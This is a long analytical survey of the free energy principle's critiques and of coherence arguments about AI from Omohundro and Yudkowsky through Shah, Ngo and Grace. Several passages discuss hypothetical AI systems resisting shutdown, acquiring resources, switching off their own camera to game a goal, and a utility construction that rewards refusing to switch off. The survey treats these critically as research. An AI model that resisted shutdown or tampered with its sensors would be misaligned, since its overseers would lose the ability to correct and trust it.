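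Byrnes objects that people can want one thing and expect another, as when a student very much wants to pass an exam but expects to fail. Levine's version can describe this student because it keeps the agent's predictions separate from its goal distribution. But calling the goals a "prediction" is then only a choice of words, and the mathematics no longer supports the claim that desire is a kind of expectation.

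The information term does add some content. An indifferent utility function fits any behaviour, but an active-inference agent with a flat goal distribution would choose whatever was most informative, so an observer who saw the agent choose a less informative option could rule that distribution out. The term also makes the scale of the utilities matter. Doubling all the walker's utilities changes no choice under expected utility, but it halves the relative weight of information in expected free energy. These constraints are fairly weak, because a theorist can always explain an uninformative choice by a steep enough preference for what the agent saw. Levine's goals also concern single observations, so they can't describe someone who wants tea on Mondays and coffee on Tuesdays unless observations are individuated finely enough for "tea on Monday" to count as one.

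### Wald's complete class theorem

Even if any goals will do, the beliefs may still be constrained. A decision rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. The *complete class theorem*, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, implies that when there are finitely many states, every admissible rule maximises expected utility for some prior.

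With the utilities above, leaving the umbrella at home gives the walker 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather, and taking it gives 8 either way. Both rules are admissible. Leaving it is best for any prior that gives rain less than a 20% chance, and taking it is best for any prior above that. Carrying the umbrella but refusing to open it gives 0 in rain and 8 in dry weather, which is worse in rain than using it and no better in dry weather. No prior makes this rule best, so the theorem does rule out some behaviour.

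It does so only if the utilities are fixed beforehand. Someone who enjoys carrying a closed umbrella may well be maximising expected utility. For admissible rules, the theorem guarantees only that some prior exists, however odd. A man who carries an umbrella across the Sahara every day is Bayesian if his prior for rain is above 20%. He is also Bayesian if he gives rain a 10% chance and assigns −20 to getting soaked, since leaving the umbrella behind would then have an expected utility of 7. We can't tell from his behaviour which combination of prior and utilities he has.

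Ramstead and colleagues mention the theorem as a possible justification for treating things as optimal Bayesian reasoners. The theorem alone can't justify this, because it applies only to rules that are already admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in every case and better in some. Nobody has shown that the behaviour of stones, fish or AI systems always meets this condition.

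### Does the mathematics cover living things?

Several mathematicians and neuroscientists have argued that the principle applies to far fewer systems than its supporters claimed. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that Friston's papers used two definitions of a Markov blanket. One says that the inside and the outside affect each other only through the boundary, and the other says that they are statistically independent once we know the boundary's present state. They proved that neither definition implies the other.

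Two systems that interact only through a boundary are not necessarily independent given the boundary's current state. Suppose two people in separate rooms communicate only by passing notes through a slot. Even given the note now in the slot, what one person knows is not independent of what the other knows, because both remember the earlier notes.

Biehl and colleagues also examined the lemma used to interpret physical motion as inference. Under this lemma, we can rewrite the system's motion as a descent on free energy for some belief determined by the internal states. They proved by counterexample that this is false if the belief depends only on the internal states. If the belief may also depend on the boundary, the lemma is trivially true, because we can define the belief as the exact posterior. An assumption that some later papers adopt to repair the argument also prevents the sensory states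 from directly influencing the internal states, so it is unclear why anyone should call them sensory.

Friston and colleagues replied that some of these observations were correct but that none undermined the principle. It applies only where blankets arise from *sparse coupling*, in which no part of the system responds directly to all the other parts, and they admitted that early papers hadn't made this explicit. They also held that Biehl and colleagues had missed that the beliefs are defined for average internal states, not momentary ones. The gap between the system's "belief" and the exact posterior has no upper limit, but they saw no difficulty in this, because the gap only needs a lower limit for free energy to stay above surprise. That is true, but it means a system can minimise free energy in the required sense while its beliefs are wildly wrong.

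Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues then challenged the appeal to averages in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021). They examined the simplest systems that could qualify, whose parts influence each other weakly and linearly. The required conditions held only in a narrow range of cases, typically where agent and environment influence each other symmetrically, which living things and their surroundings usually don't.

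Even where the conditions hold, the average motion may be a poor guide to what the system does. Aguilera and colleagues compare it with the claim that a population maximises fitness on average, from which we can infer very little about how one animal will behave. The average leaves out how the system reached its present state. In one of their models, with two variables, the state spirals in towards a resting point while the average flow points away from it.

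Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that two of these derivations are largely correct but denies that they are fatal to the principle. He conjectures that a version about whole paths, instead of momentary states, will restore its explanatory power. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept that the equations were ambiguous but dispute how the critics handled surprise and free energy. *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022) works out when sparse coupling produces a blanket and when it doesn't, but leaves open whether realistic systems qualify. The version about paths applies to more systems, but it measures surprise by how far a path departs from the expected one, so it specifies even less about which path to expect.

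These criticisms are hard to reconcile with the complaint that the principle is empty. A principle that excludes most simple systems rules something out, and whether a given brain has a Markov blanket is a factual question. No organism is strictly in a steady state, since all organisms age and die. Physicists treat planets as points because the error hardly matters, but nobody has shown that the errors from the free energy argument's approximations matter as little.

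Philosophers have questioned the step from a statistical blanket to a real boundary. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, distinguish "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, from "Friston blankets". A Pearl blanket is a feature of a model and can change when the modeller adds a variable. A Friston blanket is supposed to be the actual edge of an agent, which could settle whether a notebook or a smartphone is part of someone's mind. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that research supports Pearl blankets, which can settle few philosophical questions, and that Friston blankets need strong further assumptions. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reply that the two kinds lie on a continuum. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) goes further than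 Bruineberg and colleagues and doubts that Friston blankets would settle the philosophical questions even if we accepted them.

### If it can't be false, what is it for?

Defenders and critics now largely agree that nobody can refute the principle itself, so their disagreement is about whether it is useful. Ramstead and colleagues, in a June 2025 revision, say that it has "no empirical content" and that trying to falsify it would be like trying to falsify calculus. Only particular models built with it can be wrong, and they add that the choice of model "does most of the heavy lifting". Byrnes calls the principle an "unfalsifiable tautology", but says the same of every theorem in mathematics.

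Byrnes compares the free energy principle with Noether's theorem, which connects symmetries in the laws of physics with conserved quantities. Physicists who avoided Noether's theorem would have to keep proving special cases of it, but he finds that he can avoid the free energy principle without this problem. His test is a thermostat, which in the principle's vocabulary "predicts" that the room will stay warm and switches on the heater to make the prediction come true. He asks what happens if the switch is sticky, if two thermostats must both close before the heater starts, or if the heater can start only once an hour. Anyone who thinks of the thermostat as a feedback device can answer quickly. Byrnes bets that people who think of it as a predictor would struggle, and that even the experts among them would quietly switch to the feedback view.

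He also points out that this vocabulary puts a thermostat and a weather-forecasting supercomputer in the same category, although only the supercomputer produces a signal designed to match a future one. That seems a drawback, because brains and some AI systems are worth studying partly because they build explicit forecasts and plan with them.

Leventov replies that feedback diagrams suit devices that people design, and may suit brains and trained neural networks much less well. He also cites DishBrain, a 2022 experiment in which researchers grew neurons on an array of electrodes connected to a simulated game of Pong. The researchers took from active inference the idea that neurons would change their activity to avoid unpredictable input, so they gave the cultures regular stimulation after a hit and random stimulation after a miss. The cultures appeared to improve within five minutes, while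 the control conditions showed no such learning. The theory did lead to an experiment that could have failed, but failure would have counted against a claim about neurons, not against the principle. There may also be simpler explanations for the result, such as random stimulation disrupting whatever pattern of activity came before a miss.

Defenders often compare the principle with the principle of least action in physics, which says roughly that a moving body takes the path that minimises a total called the action. Like Newton's second law, least action rules out almost nothing until physicists specify a formula for the action, yet it is very valuable. That doesn't show that the free energy principle is valuable too. We could also declare a principle of prime action, which says that every body moves so that its action is a prime number. With enough ingenuity in choosing formulas, no motion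 would refute it. Least action is more valuable because it gives short, simple formulas for the motions that occur and has led physicists to new results for centuries, whereas prime action would presumably need a contorted formula for each case. The free energy principle should therefore be judged by whether it gives shorter descriptions of brains and bacteria than the alternatives do, and nobody has made that comparison in general.

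A different defence compares the principle with natural selection. The theory of evolution is also meant to explain all of life, and biologists don't think it absurd for that reason. Proof that it couldn't explain the eight eyes of spiders would cast doubt on the whole theory. So a theory this fundamental may have to hold universally or not at all, and we should judge it by the evidence.

That is a sensible way to defend a hypothesis, but it is hard to reconcile with the comparison to calculus, because no evidence could support or undermine calculus in the way that fossils support evolution. Someone who cites brain imaging in favour of the free energy principle, but dismisses unfavourable results on the grounds that principles have no empirical content, is using what Shackel would call a motte and bailey.

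*The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* (2025) makes the harshest case against the principle. It argues that the principle relabels feedback control as "active inference", counts every outcome as a success and has not produced one new testable prediction about brains or behaviour. It calls for neuroscientists to retire the principle immediately. The paper is right that nothing could refute the principle, but defenders have already conceded this. The criticism about predictions is more serious, because a framework is justified by the hypotheses it leads people to test. DishBrain may be an exception to the claim that the principle has produced no new predictions.

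### What people infer about AI

Leventov likes the principle mainly because it may help with alignment. He reasons that nobody knows how future AI systems will work, so a strategy for aligning them needs concepts that apply to any design. On his account, "goals are just beliefs about the future" in all of them. Concepts this general are harmless as vocabulary, but an engineer who learns only that a system has a goal distribution has learned nothing about what the system will do. Predicting that requires evidence about which distribution the particular system has.

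Active inference also makes a specific assumption about goals, since Levine's goal distribution covers observations rather than the state of the world. An agent with such goals could satisfy them by tampering with its own senses. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) mentions a cleaning robot that switches off its camera so that it sees no mess. The value of information would count against this, because the robot learns less without its camera, but a strong enough preference for seeing no mess would outweigh it. The prediction that such a robot will cheat therefore depends on the assumption that its goals concern what it observes. A robot whose goals concerned the floor itself would have no reason to switch off the camera.

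The principle does not imply that advanced AI systems will resist being switched off. Anything that persists avoids the states in which it would cease to exist, but its typical states include whatever regularly happens to it. An office computer that people switch off every evening still persists, and being off is one of its least surprising states. Kiefer describes what one would have to add to conclude that an agent would resist. If an agent tries to keep certain internal variables near target values, and if those variables would move far out of range before it was destroyed, then it could come to "want" to avoid destruction. A clean shutdown needn't move these variables out of range beforehand, so even with this objective the conclusion depends on how the designers define the variables and on what the agent predicts.

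Kiefer himself infers nearly the opposite, that today's AI systems have no real motivation. He argues that desire arises in living things because random fluctuations at the smallest scale influence what the whole organism does. Digital computers suppress such fluctuations to run programs exactly as written, so he concludes that the programs have no drive of their own. He thinks this counts against the fear that such systems will spontaneously become successful schemers.

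The free energy principle alone doesn't support this conclusion. Kiefer admits that his basic account of agency "seems to rule nothing out", because the chips in a computer also fluctuate and we can describe them in the same terms as a cell. To exclude digital systems, he adds the premise that a real agent's physical heat and noise must directly carry out its thinking. Many philosophers would reject this premise because they hold that a mind depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Even if Kiefer is right, it is doubtful that digital systems are therefore safe. He expects systems without real motivation to exploit flaws in their reward functions, and whether such systems have genuine desires makes little difference to the people affected.

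Kiefer also suggests that a powerful text predictor could in theory learn to seize resources so that it receives only easily predictable inputs. This is the dark room problem again, except that the predictor's behaviour would endanger others. The risk depends on how the model is trained. When a language model learns from a fixed collection of text, its predictions don't change which words come next, so training doesn't favour making the world more predictable. Training might favour this if the model learned from the consequences of its own outputs and was rewarded for accurate prediction.

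*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) proposes to build AI on the principle directly. In its design, many small units gain energy by compressing and predicting data efficiently, use energy for processing, and dissolve when they run out. The paper treats the principle as a physical law under which units that happen to minimise free energy persist, so they need no instruction to do so. But they persist because of the rules for gaining and losing energy, which the designers chose. If those rules rewarded large errors, the units that persisted would be bad predictors. The rules also bring back the old problem, because a unit that could choose its own data would do best by finding something trivial to predict.

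Conclusions about consciousness need yet another premise. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy in noisy permutation networks* (2026) notes that surprise can equal minimised free energy in a physical system that isn't performing Bayesian inference. The fact that an AI system fits the equations therefore doesn't show that it infers anything. Anyone who takes the fit as a sign of experience would also have to explain why it isn't one in a stone, which fits the equations too.

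## Coherence arguments about AI from 2008 to 2019: the claim and the construction that fits any policy

The best-known argument that AI systems will resist being switched off comes from expected utility theory. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems able to improve themselves will turn their goals into utility functions, and that almost all of them will then guard those functions, protect themselves and acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) applied this argument to a chess-playing robot, which would try to stop anyone from unplugging it because it can't play chess when it is off. The robot would also break into other machines to copy itself, and would steal resources because more resources help with almost any goal.

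Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, later developed the part of this reasoning that leads from wasted resources to utility functions. Together their writings suggest the following *coherence argument*:

1. If a system's choices don't fit any utility function, it can lose things it values and get nothing it values in return.
2. Strong enough optimisation removes such losses.
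3. So a sufficiently advanced AI system will look like an expected utility maximiser.
4. Expected utility maximisers protect themselves and gather resources, which makes them dangerous.

*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) lays out the first three steps in much the same way, then disputes the first. Neither Omohundro nor Yudkowsky presented all four steps in this form, and what each of them took for granted matters.

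### Paying to go in circles

Omohundro's example of a self-inflicted loss is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, so drives around in circles. Yudkowsky adds prices in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page on Arbital, a former reference website on mathematics and AI alignment. A traveller in Berkeley pays $50 for a taxi to San Francisco, another $50 to go on to San Jose and $50 more to get back to Berkeley, each time because the next city seems better. The traveller has spent $150 to end up in the same place.

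Suppose each city has a fixed utility and $50 is worth some positive amount m. San Francisco's utility must then exceed Berkeley's by more than m, San Jose's must exceed San Francisco's by more than m, and Berkeley's must exceed San Jose's by more than m. Together, these inequalities require Berkeley's utility to exceed itself by more than 3m, which is impossible.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Arbital, 2017), Yudkowsky gives similar examples of other kinds of inconsistency. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She now has 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better not to trade. Someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails would swap an apple for a gamble that pays 0.8 apples either way, because they would value the gamble at 0.6 × 0.8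 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples.

The common preferences in the Allais choices can also cost money. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person gets to play, and a switch sets whether they play for a certain million or a 90% chance of five million. Before the toss, they pay a penny to set the switch to the riskier option. If they win the toss, they can now get the million for certain, so they pay another penny to set the switch back. In each story the person follows a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy would have given them more of something they want and no less of anything else.

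Yudkowsky says in a footnote that these are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem should exist, not theorems. For the real argument he points to Wald's complete class theorem. As the umbrella example showed, that theorem rules out behaviour only once we have fixed the utilities. The taxi story also requires us to fix what the traveller wants, because the fares aren't wasted if the traveller enjoys riding in circles. Yudkowsky says he assumes a consistent preference for money, and adds that the money can stand for anything useful, such as time.

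### Why optimisation should remove the losses

Omohundro thought that competition already makes people and animals more rational, because rivals look for weaknesses to exploit. Markets and natural selection act only on the weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting, but an AI system that examines its own design could look for all its weaknesses and remove any that don't take too many resources to fix.

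On Yudkowsky's account, a system may stop taking the taxi rides even if nobody cares about rationality as such. The system may notice that it has lost $150, or its programmers may notice and change it. A training process that rewards results will also favour a version that skips the rides.

No real system could be perfectly coherent, because checking every belief against every other would take too much computing. Suppose an AI system estimates how likely a mathematical statement is to be true, then how likely it is that both the statement and a certain lemma are true. If the lemma suggests a proof, the second estimate may be higher, although two statements can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone. Yudkowsky therefore claims only that people won't be able to predict any large, specific incoherence in an advanced system, because the system could find and correct any mistake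 simple enough for us to foresee.

The Arbital article on optimised agents lists several ways even this could fail. If an incoherence does the system no harm, nobody would have a reason to remove it. Developers might also get a powerful system by running known algorithms on an enormous amount of hardware, and then prevent it from improving itself. The practical conclusion is only that our predictions about advanced AI shouldn't depict it as visibly incoherent. The article doesn't show that a coherent system would be dangerous.

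This part of the argument is fairly plausible, because training tends to remove behaviour that wastes whatever it rewards. But what counts as waste depends on what the developers chose to reward. If they rewarded laps between the three cities, training would teach the system to take more taxis.

The argument from utility functions to danger needs a further assumption, which Omohundro made at the start by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by acting in the world. Even then, the danger depends on the goal. A robot whose goal is to win as many chess games as possible over the coming years has a reason to protect itself. If its utility function covers only the final board position of the current game, being unplugged afterwards doesn't affect its utility. Dedicated chess engines have beaten the best human players for decades without resisting being closed.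 Omohundro notes a similar dependence on the goal when he observes that a robot whose utility is the number in its own win counter could increase that number without playing any chess.

The term "expected utility maximiser" therefore changes meaning between the third step and the fourth. At first it covers any system whose choices fit some utility function. In the fourth step, which is about danger, it means something closer to a system that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calls such a system goal-directed.

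### A utility function for every policy

Rohin Shah showed in 2018 that the first meaning fits every policy. For any policy, we can define a utility function U so that U(h, a) is 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 if it wouldn't. A system that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, the maximum. Every policy therefore maximises some utility function, so saying that a system maximises expected utility rules out no behaviour until somebody restricts the function. One of Shah's readers had already called this the Texas sharpshooter utility function, after the marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

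Suppose we connect a robot's motors to a random number generator, so that its arm keeps twitching left or right. After 20 twitches, we can write a utility function that gives 1 to each twitch that occurred and 0 to the alternatives. Specifying this function takes 20 bits, as many as listing the twitches, and we can't do it until the twitching is over. If the robot breaks down after the twentieth twitch, we can give breaking down at that moment a utility of 1 too. To describe the robot's random policy instead of a single run, we can give both directions a utility of 1, so that the robot is indifferent between them.

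A robot that *wanted* to twitch as many times as possible would, by contrast, have a reason to guard its power supply and to stop anyone from dismantling it. Shah agrees that such a robot would be a threat if it were superintelligent. Both robots are expected utility maximisers in the wide sense, so we can't use that description to determine which one we have built.

One objection is that the twitching robot isn't intelligent, and the argument concerns only intelligent systems. Shah replies that a system could contain an excellent model of the world, including how to bring about many different results, without ever using it to choose its actions. Nobody would want to build such a system, but that is a fact about the people who build AI, so the argument needs it as a separate premise.

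Shah also applies the argument to a world without chance, where the AI could predict everything. The danger from AI would presumably remain in such a world. But most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern gambles, so we could learn little more from the theorem than that the system's preferences are transitive. It would be very strange to be able to infer from this alone that the system will take over the world.

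The common claim that even a slightly wrong utility function could lead to disaster is also much less convincing when any function counts. Suppose a function gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, but somebody accidentally gives a 1 to a history in which a person needlessly stubs a toe. That mistake is harmless. Worries about slight errors make more sense for functions built from a few broad concepts, such as whether people's experiences should reflect reality, but a system that maximises such a function is already goal-directed. Shah also expects a system that maximises a utility function explicitly written into it to usually be goal-directed, because such a function has to be fairly simple.

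### The off switch in the construction

Shah pointed out that the idea wasn't new, and cited *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* by Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), most of whom were at the AI company DeepMind. They proposed training one model to learn from users' feedback what they want, and training an agent to get high reward from that model. To show that a suitable reward function exists, they took the set H of all histories in which an agent behaves as its user intends, and rewarded the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belonged to H. As long as H isn't empty, an agent that maximises this reward will behave as intended.

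One of the paper's authors noticed that Shah's function differs from this one in a way that matters when a policy can end its own run. Take a task of ten steps and a policy that switches the system off at step 2. A system that follows this policy acts twice and gets 2. A system that refuses to switch itself off at step 2 gets nothing for that step, but if it then does whatever the policy prescribes for the remaining eight steps, it gets 9 in total. (A policy covers every history, including those in which the system should have been off.)

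| What the system does | Total if every conforming action earns 1 | Total if earning stops at the first deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Switches itself off at step 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Refuses at step 2, then conforms | 9 | 1 |

So Shah's original function, which was supposed to fit every policy, gives this system a reason to resist being switched off. Giving no more utility after the first deviation fixes this. The rule that Leike and colleagues used does so, because a history that has left H can't return to it. A system that first deviates at step k then gets k − 1 in total, while one that conforms at that step already has k. Deviating therefore never gives more utility than conforming, whatever the environment is like or the system believes about it. Shah replied that he had assumed the run never ends, in which case either function works.

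Leike and colleagues' use of the construction is harmless because they wanted to show only that a suitable function exists. They immediately added that this leaves open whether a model could represent the function, learn it from a reasonable amount of feedback and generalise correctly, and whether the trained agent would then behave well enough. Most of the paper is about these questions, which are the difficult parts of their proposal.

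The co-author who corrected Shah also thought that a better version of the coherence argument might rely on the limits of physical computers. The number of histories the robot with the coloured lamp could face quadruples at every step. By step 134 there are more than 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no machine could store a policy listing a separate action for each. Any system we can build must have a far shorter description, and perhaps the short descriptions of intelligent behaviour all involve goals. Shah answered that the twitching robot is easy to build too. Physical limits exclude nearly all policies but not the simple, aimless ones, so we still need to know which simple policies people will build or training will find.

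*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* tries another way to recover the conclusion. It accepts that every system maximises some utility function, but argues that if it is a good idea for you to model a system as a maximiser, its behaviour will at least seem goal-directed to you. Nobody would use the twitching robot's utility function to predict its next twitch. This is much the same as Dennett's reason for denying that lecterns have beliefs, and it seems right. But the coherence argument shows only that we can model an advanced system as a maximiser. Whether doing so helps us predict its behaviour depends on the system. Shah's objection to Dennett-style definitions, about situations unlike any we have observed, applies here too.

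### Ngo's two definitions of coherence

In 2019 Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, asked what it would mean for an AI system's *behaviour* to be coherent. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about preferences at a single moment, between gambles with known probabilities. Most of those preferences are hypothetical because only one outcome can occur. Yudkowsky's argument is about actions that we observe over time, by a system that doesn't know everything about its surroundings. His argument therefore needs a new definition of coherence, and Ngo considered two.

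On the first reading, the system has preferences over states of the world at a given moment, and its goal is to spend its time in the states it ranks highest, regardless of how it reached them. On the second reading, it has preferences over *trajectories*, which are complete sequences of states and actions.

Ngo applied both definitions to Yudkowsky's traveller, who pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley and back to San Francisco. If only states matter, the traveller is incoherent, because they paid $150 to end up where they started. If whole trajectories matter, the traveller may prefer a life that includes the round trip. Yudkowsky evidently had states in mind, since he used the trip as an example of incoherence. Under the trajectory definition, no behaviour could be an example, because some preference always ranks the trajectory that occurred above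 all others.

The definition that uses states would exclude some sensible goals. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. Nobody could tell from a snapshot of the world whether this had happened, because records can be lost or forged. A musician who wants to play a whole song wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing she had played the rest. Many people also care about keeping promises or not doing certain things, and Ngo thinks that preferences over trajectories describe these concerns better. No coherence theorem requires a system to care only about states, so anyone who expects advanced AI to do so needs another reason.

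Even the narrower definition rules out much less than it seems to. A system that is indifferent between all states can do anything without acting against its preferences, just as a shopper who rates every basket equally can buy anything. We could exclude indifference, and one of Ngo's readers observed that this isn't very arbitrary, since if we draw the values of states at random from a continuous range, the chance of an exact tie between the best trajectories is zero. But some systems may be indifferent to most of what they affect, so we would have to decide how much indifference to allow.

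Beliefs cause a similar problem. Suppose the traveller thinks every taxi has a 10% chance of containing a lost envelope with $1,000. Each ride then has an expected gain of $100 and costs $50. Three empty taxis needn't change the traveller's mind if the traveller was sure enough about the envelopes at the start. Ngo points out that for any finite record of behaviour, some prior will justify it. We could insist on a reasonable prior, but nobody agrees on what that means, and the difficulty of choosing a reference machine for Solomonoff's learner suggests that mathematics alone won't settle it.

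Finally, the traveller never returns to exactly the same state. By the end of the trip the sun has moved, and the traveller is older and remembers three taxi rides. If every such difference counts, the traveller's choices can't conflict, because no state ever recurs. We normally ignore these details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we say they changed their mind, even though the second offer is different because they now remember refusing the first. But the theorems don't require an AI system to ignore the details that people ignore, and some of those details matter, since a memory of what San Jose is like could be well worth $50 to the traveller.

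Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, suggested grouping trajectories so that two of them count as different outcomes only if some optimisation process in our world is likely to care about the difference. No such process is likely to care exactly which way a robot twitches at each moment, so no utility function over these coarser outcomes could single out the sequence that occurred, although one that was indifferent between all outcomes would still fit the robot. Ngo replied that this makes the claim depend on facts about which goals we should expect, and that coherence arguments don't add much once we are arguing about those facts. He preferred to drop formal coherence as a way of predicting behaviour and ask instead how goal-directed a system is, a vague question but one whose vagueness is easy to see.

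### What the theorem still constrains

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still has content. Shah suggests treating it as a way to describe choices briefly. With 10 outcomes there are 45 pairs to compare, but if preferences are transitive, a single ranking covers them all. There are infinitely many gambles over the same outcomes, yet if a system obeys the axioms, we need only 10 numbers to work out which of any two gambles it prefers.

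A system's utilities can be any numbers, but they determine its choice between any two gambles unless the gambles have equal expected utility. Suppose its utilities for X, Y and Z are 100, 60 and 0. The system must then prefer a 35% chance of X to a 50% chance of Y, with Z as the alternative in both cases, because the expected utilities are 35 and 30. If it chooses the other way, it violates the axioms, even if X, Y and Z are entire histories of the universe.

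To catch a violation like this, we have to know what the system would do in several mutually exclusive situations. This is hard with a person, but we can run copies of a program from the same starting point and offer each copy a different choice. If one copy chooses X over Y, another Y over Z and another Z over X, no utility function over X, Y and Z makes each of these choices strictly best. Shah's function would still fit the program, because the history it uses includes the offer. A program can therefore fail this test only if we decide beforehand that the offer isn't part of the outcome, which is the kind of limit Broome wanted to place on his traveller.

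The same is true of tests that involve resources. A critic of Shah gave the example of a bacterium swimming for food. If we assume that it benefits from food and that swimming uses energy, we can predict how it should trade energy for food, and its behaviour might contradict the prediction. Shah agreed that expected utility theory isn't vacuous when we know this much about a system. He was criticising a more abstract argument, which starts only from the fact that a system is intelligent and concludes that it is dangerous.

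The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy accepted Shah's main point but doubted that Yudkowsky had meant to deny it. On Kosoy's reading, the coherence argument assumes that a system is goal-directed and shows that expected utility maximisation is the right mathematical model of it. This reading fits Omohundro's version well, since his definition of intelligence includes having a goal. Shah held that, whatever Yudkowsky meant, readers concluded that the theorems themselves imply goals.

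Kosoy still considers goal-directed systems the most important ones to study, because they are the main source of risk and one with the right goals might also be the best protection against the others. But knowing that they maximise expected utility doesn't help much unless we also know something about the utility function, so Kosoy concluded that researchers should look for a setting with better assumptions than those of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

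If Kosoy is right about what the argument meant, the argument gives us no reason to expect that an AI system will have goals. Shah thinks people probably will build goal-directed systems, but his reasons concern what people want from AI and how they train it.

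## Attempts since 2019 to give coherence arguments content

Since 2019 several people have tried to repair the coherence argument by adding a premise, so that the claim "advanced AI will look like an expected utility maximiser" rules out some behaviour or at least implies that it is unlikely. Some of these premises concern the argument's first step, from avoidable losses to utility functions, and others concern the second, from utility functions to danger.

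### Outcomes that somebody could care about

Wei Dai suggested counting only the differences that some optimisation process is likely to care about, which requires a list of those differences. Suppose the list for a delivery robot contains only the parcel's position and the charge left in the battery. If the robot carries the parcel from A to B, on to C and back to A, the parcel ends up where it started and the battery has less charge. If the robot prefers a fuller battery, it would have done better to stay put. The robot can therefore fail the coherence test, which was impossible when every route counted as a separate outcome.

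It is hard to decide what belongs on the list. Carousel passengers pay to end up where they started, and both they and the owner care whether the ride happens. If "was carried round in a circle" belongs on the list for passengers, we need a reason to leave it off for parcels. As Ngo objected, that reason will be a fact about what people or AI systems want.

Dai also pointed out that Yudkowsky had limited the claim to highly optimised systems. Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that any agent capable enough to affect humanity's survival will have been under strong, general pressure to perform well. People could dispute this empirical estimate. One participant would have put the figure above 95%, but wasn't sure what "optimised" meant, since even a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route is highly optimised for its job.

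### A pressure on systems that already want something

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objected that Shah had treated the matter as one of logical implication, when coherence could make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Shah's construction shows only that coherence considerations never reduce the probability of a sequence of actions to zero, which is a weak limit on their influence.

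She adds the premise that systems have internal preferences and beliefs, which may conflict even when their behaviour looks fine. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

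Grace's AI example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 and can't attend the classes. If the assistant simply likes agreeing to offers, it has done well. But if it wants its owner to have money and a gym membership, preferably a good one, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to change how it chooses. Its developers have a similar reason to change it, and a rival assistant without this fault may replace it.

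Grace expects such a system to change into something close to the original but less wasteful. Suppose a creature will swap red balls for blue ones and back at any rate from ten to fifteen blue balls per red one. A trader can sell it a red ball for fifteen blue ones and buy it back for ten. The creature is more likely to settle on a rate of about twelve than to start valuing one particular sequence of red and blue balls. Once it stops working against itself, it will also have more effect on the world. Grace compares this to a company that stops rotating between three chief executives with different plans. Hardly any systems would end up like the twitching robot, because hardly any start out close to it.

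She doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong this pressure is. People still make the inconsistent Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise finds only some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goal-directedness, in systems that are already slightly goal-directed.

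The pressure towards coherence also has no fixed direction. A system that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X can become consistent by reversing any one of the three preferences. Depending on which it reverses, it will rank X, Y or Z first, and coherence doesn't favour any of these outcomes. A system that trades fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays and ten on other days is already consistent, so it has no reason to change, though its owner may have a reason to change it. Grace imagines an owner who would never pay more than $13 for a red ball, and whose AI pays $15 because it is Tuesday. The owner will want to fix the AI, but only because the owner's preferences ignore the day of the week.

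Shah accepted most of this. In the comments, Grace distinguished having goals weakly (having some drive towards something at least some of the time) from having them strongly (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). Shah agreed that coherence could push a system from weak goals towards strong ones. He had objected to an earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all. He doubted that GPT-3 could accurately be described as caring about things, and thought it had once been plausible that superintelligence might come from expert systems, programs that answer questions by applying stored rules. Both thought this pressure probably doesn't exist for a system with no goals, and neither knew how strong it is for a system with weak ones.

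Ngo's more fundamental reply was that nobody yet knows what it means for a real system, rather than one in a formal model, to maximise expected utility. He compared utility to health points in a computer game, which a character loses by taking damage and dies without. We could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better, and real people do die if they take too much damage. But a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, answered that a proof that such points exist would still greatly help doctors decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed that it would help with triage, but still didn't think it would help anyone design a liver.

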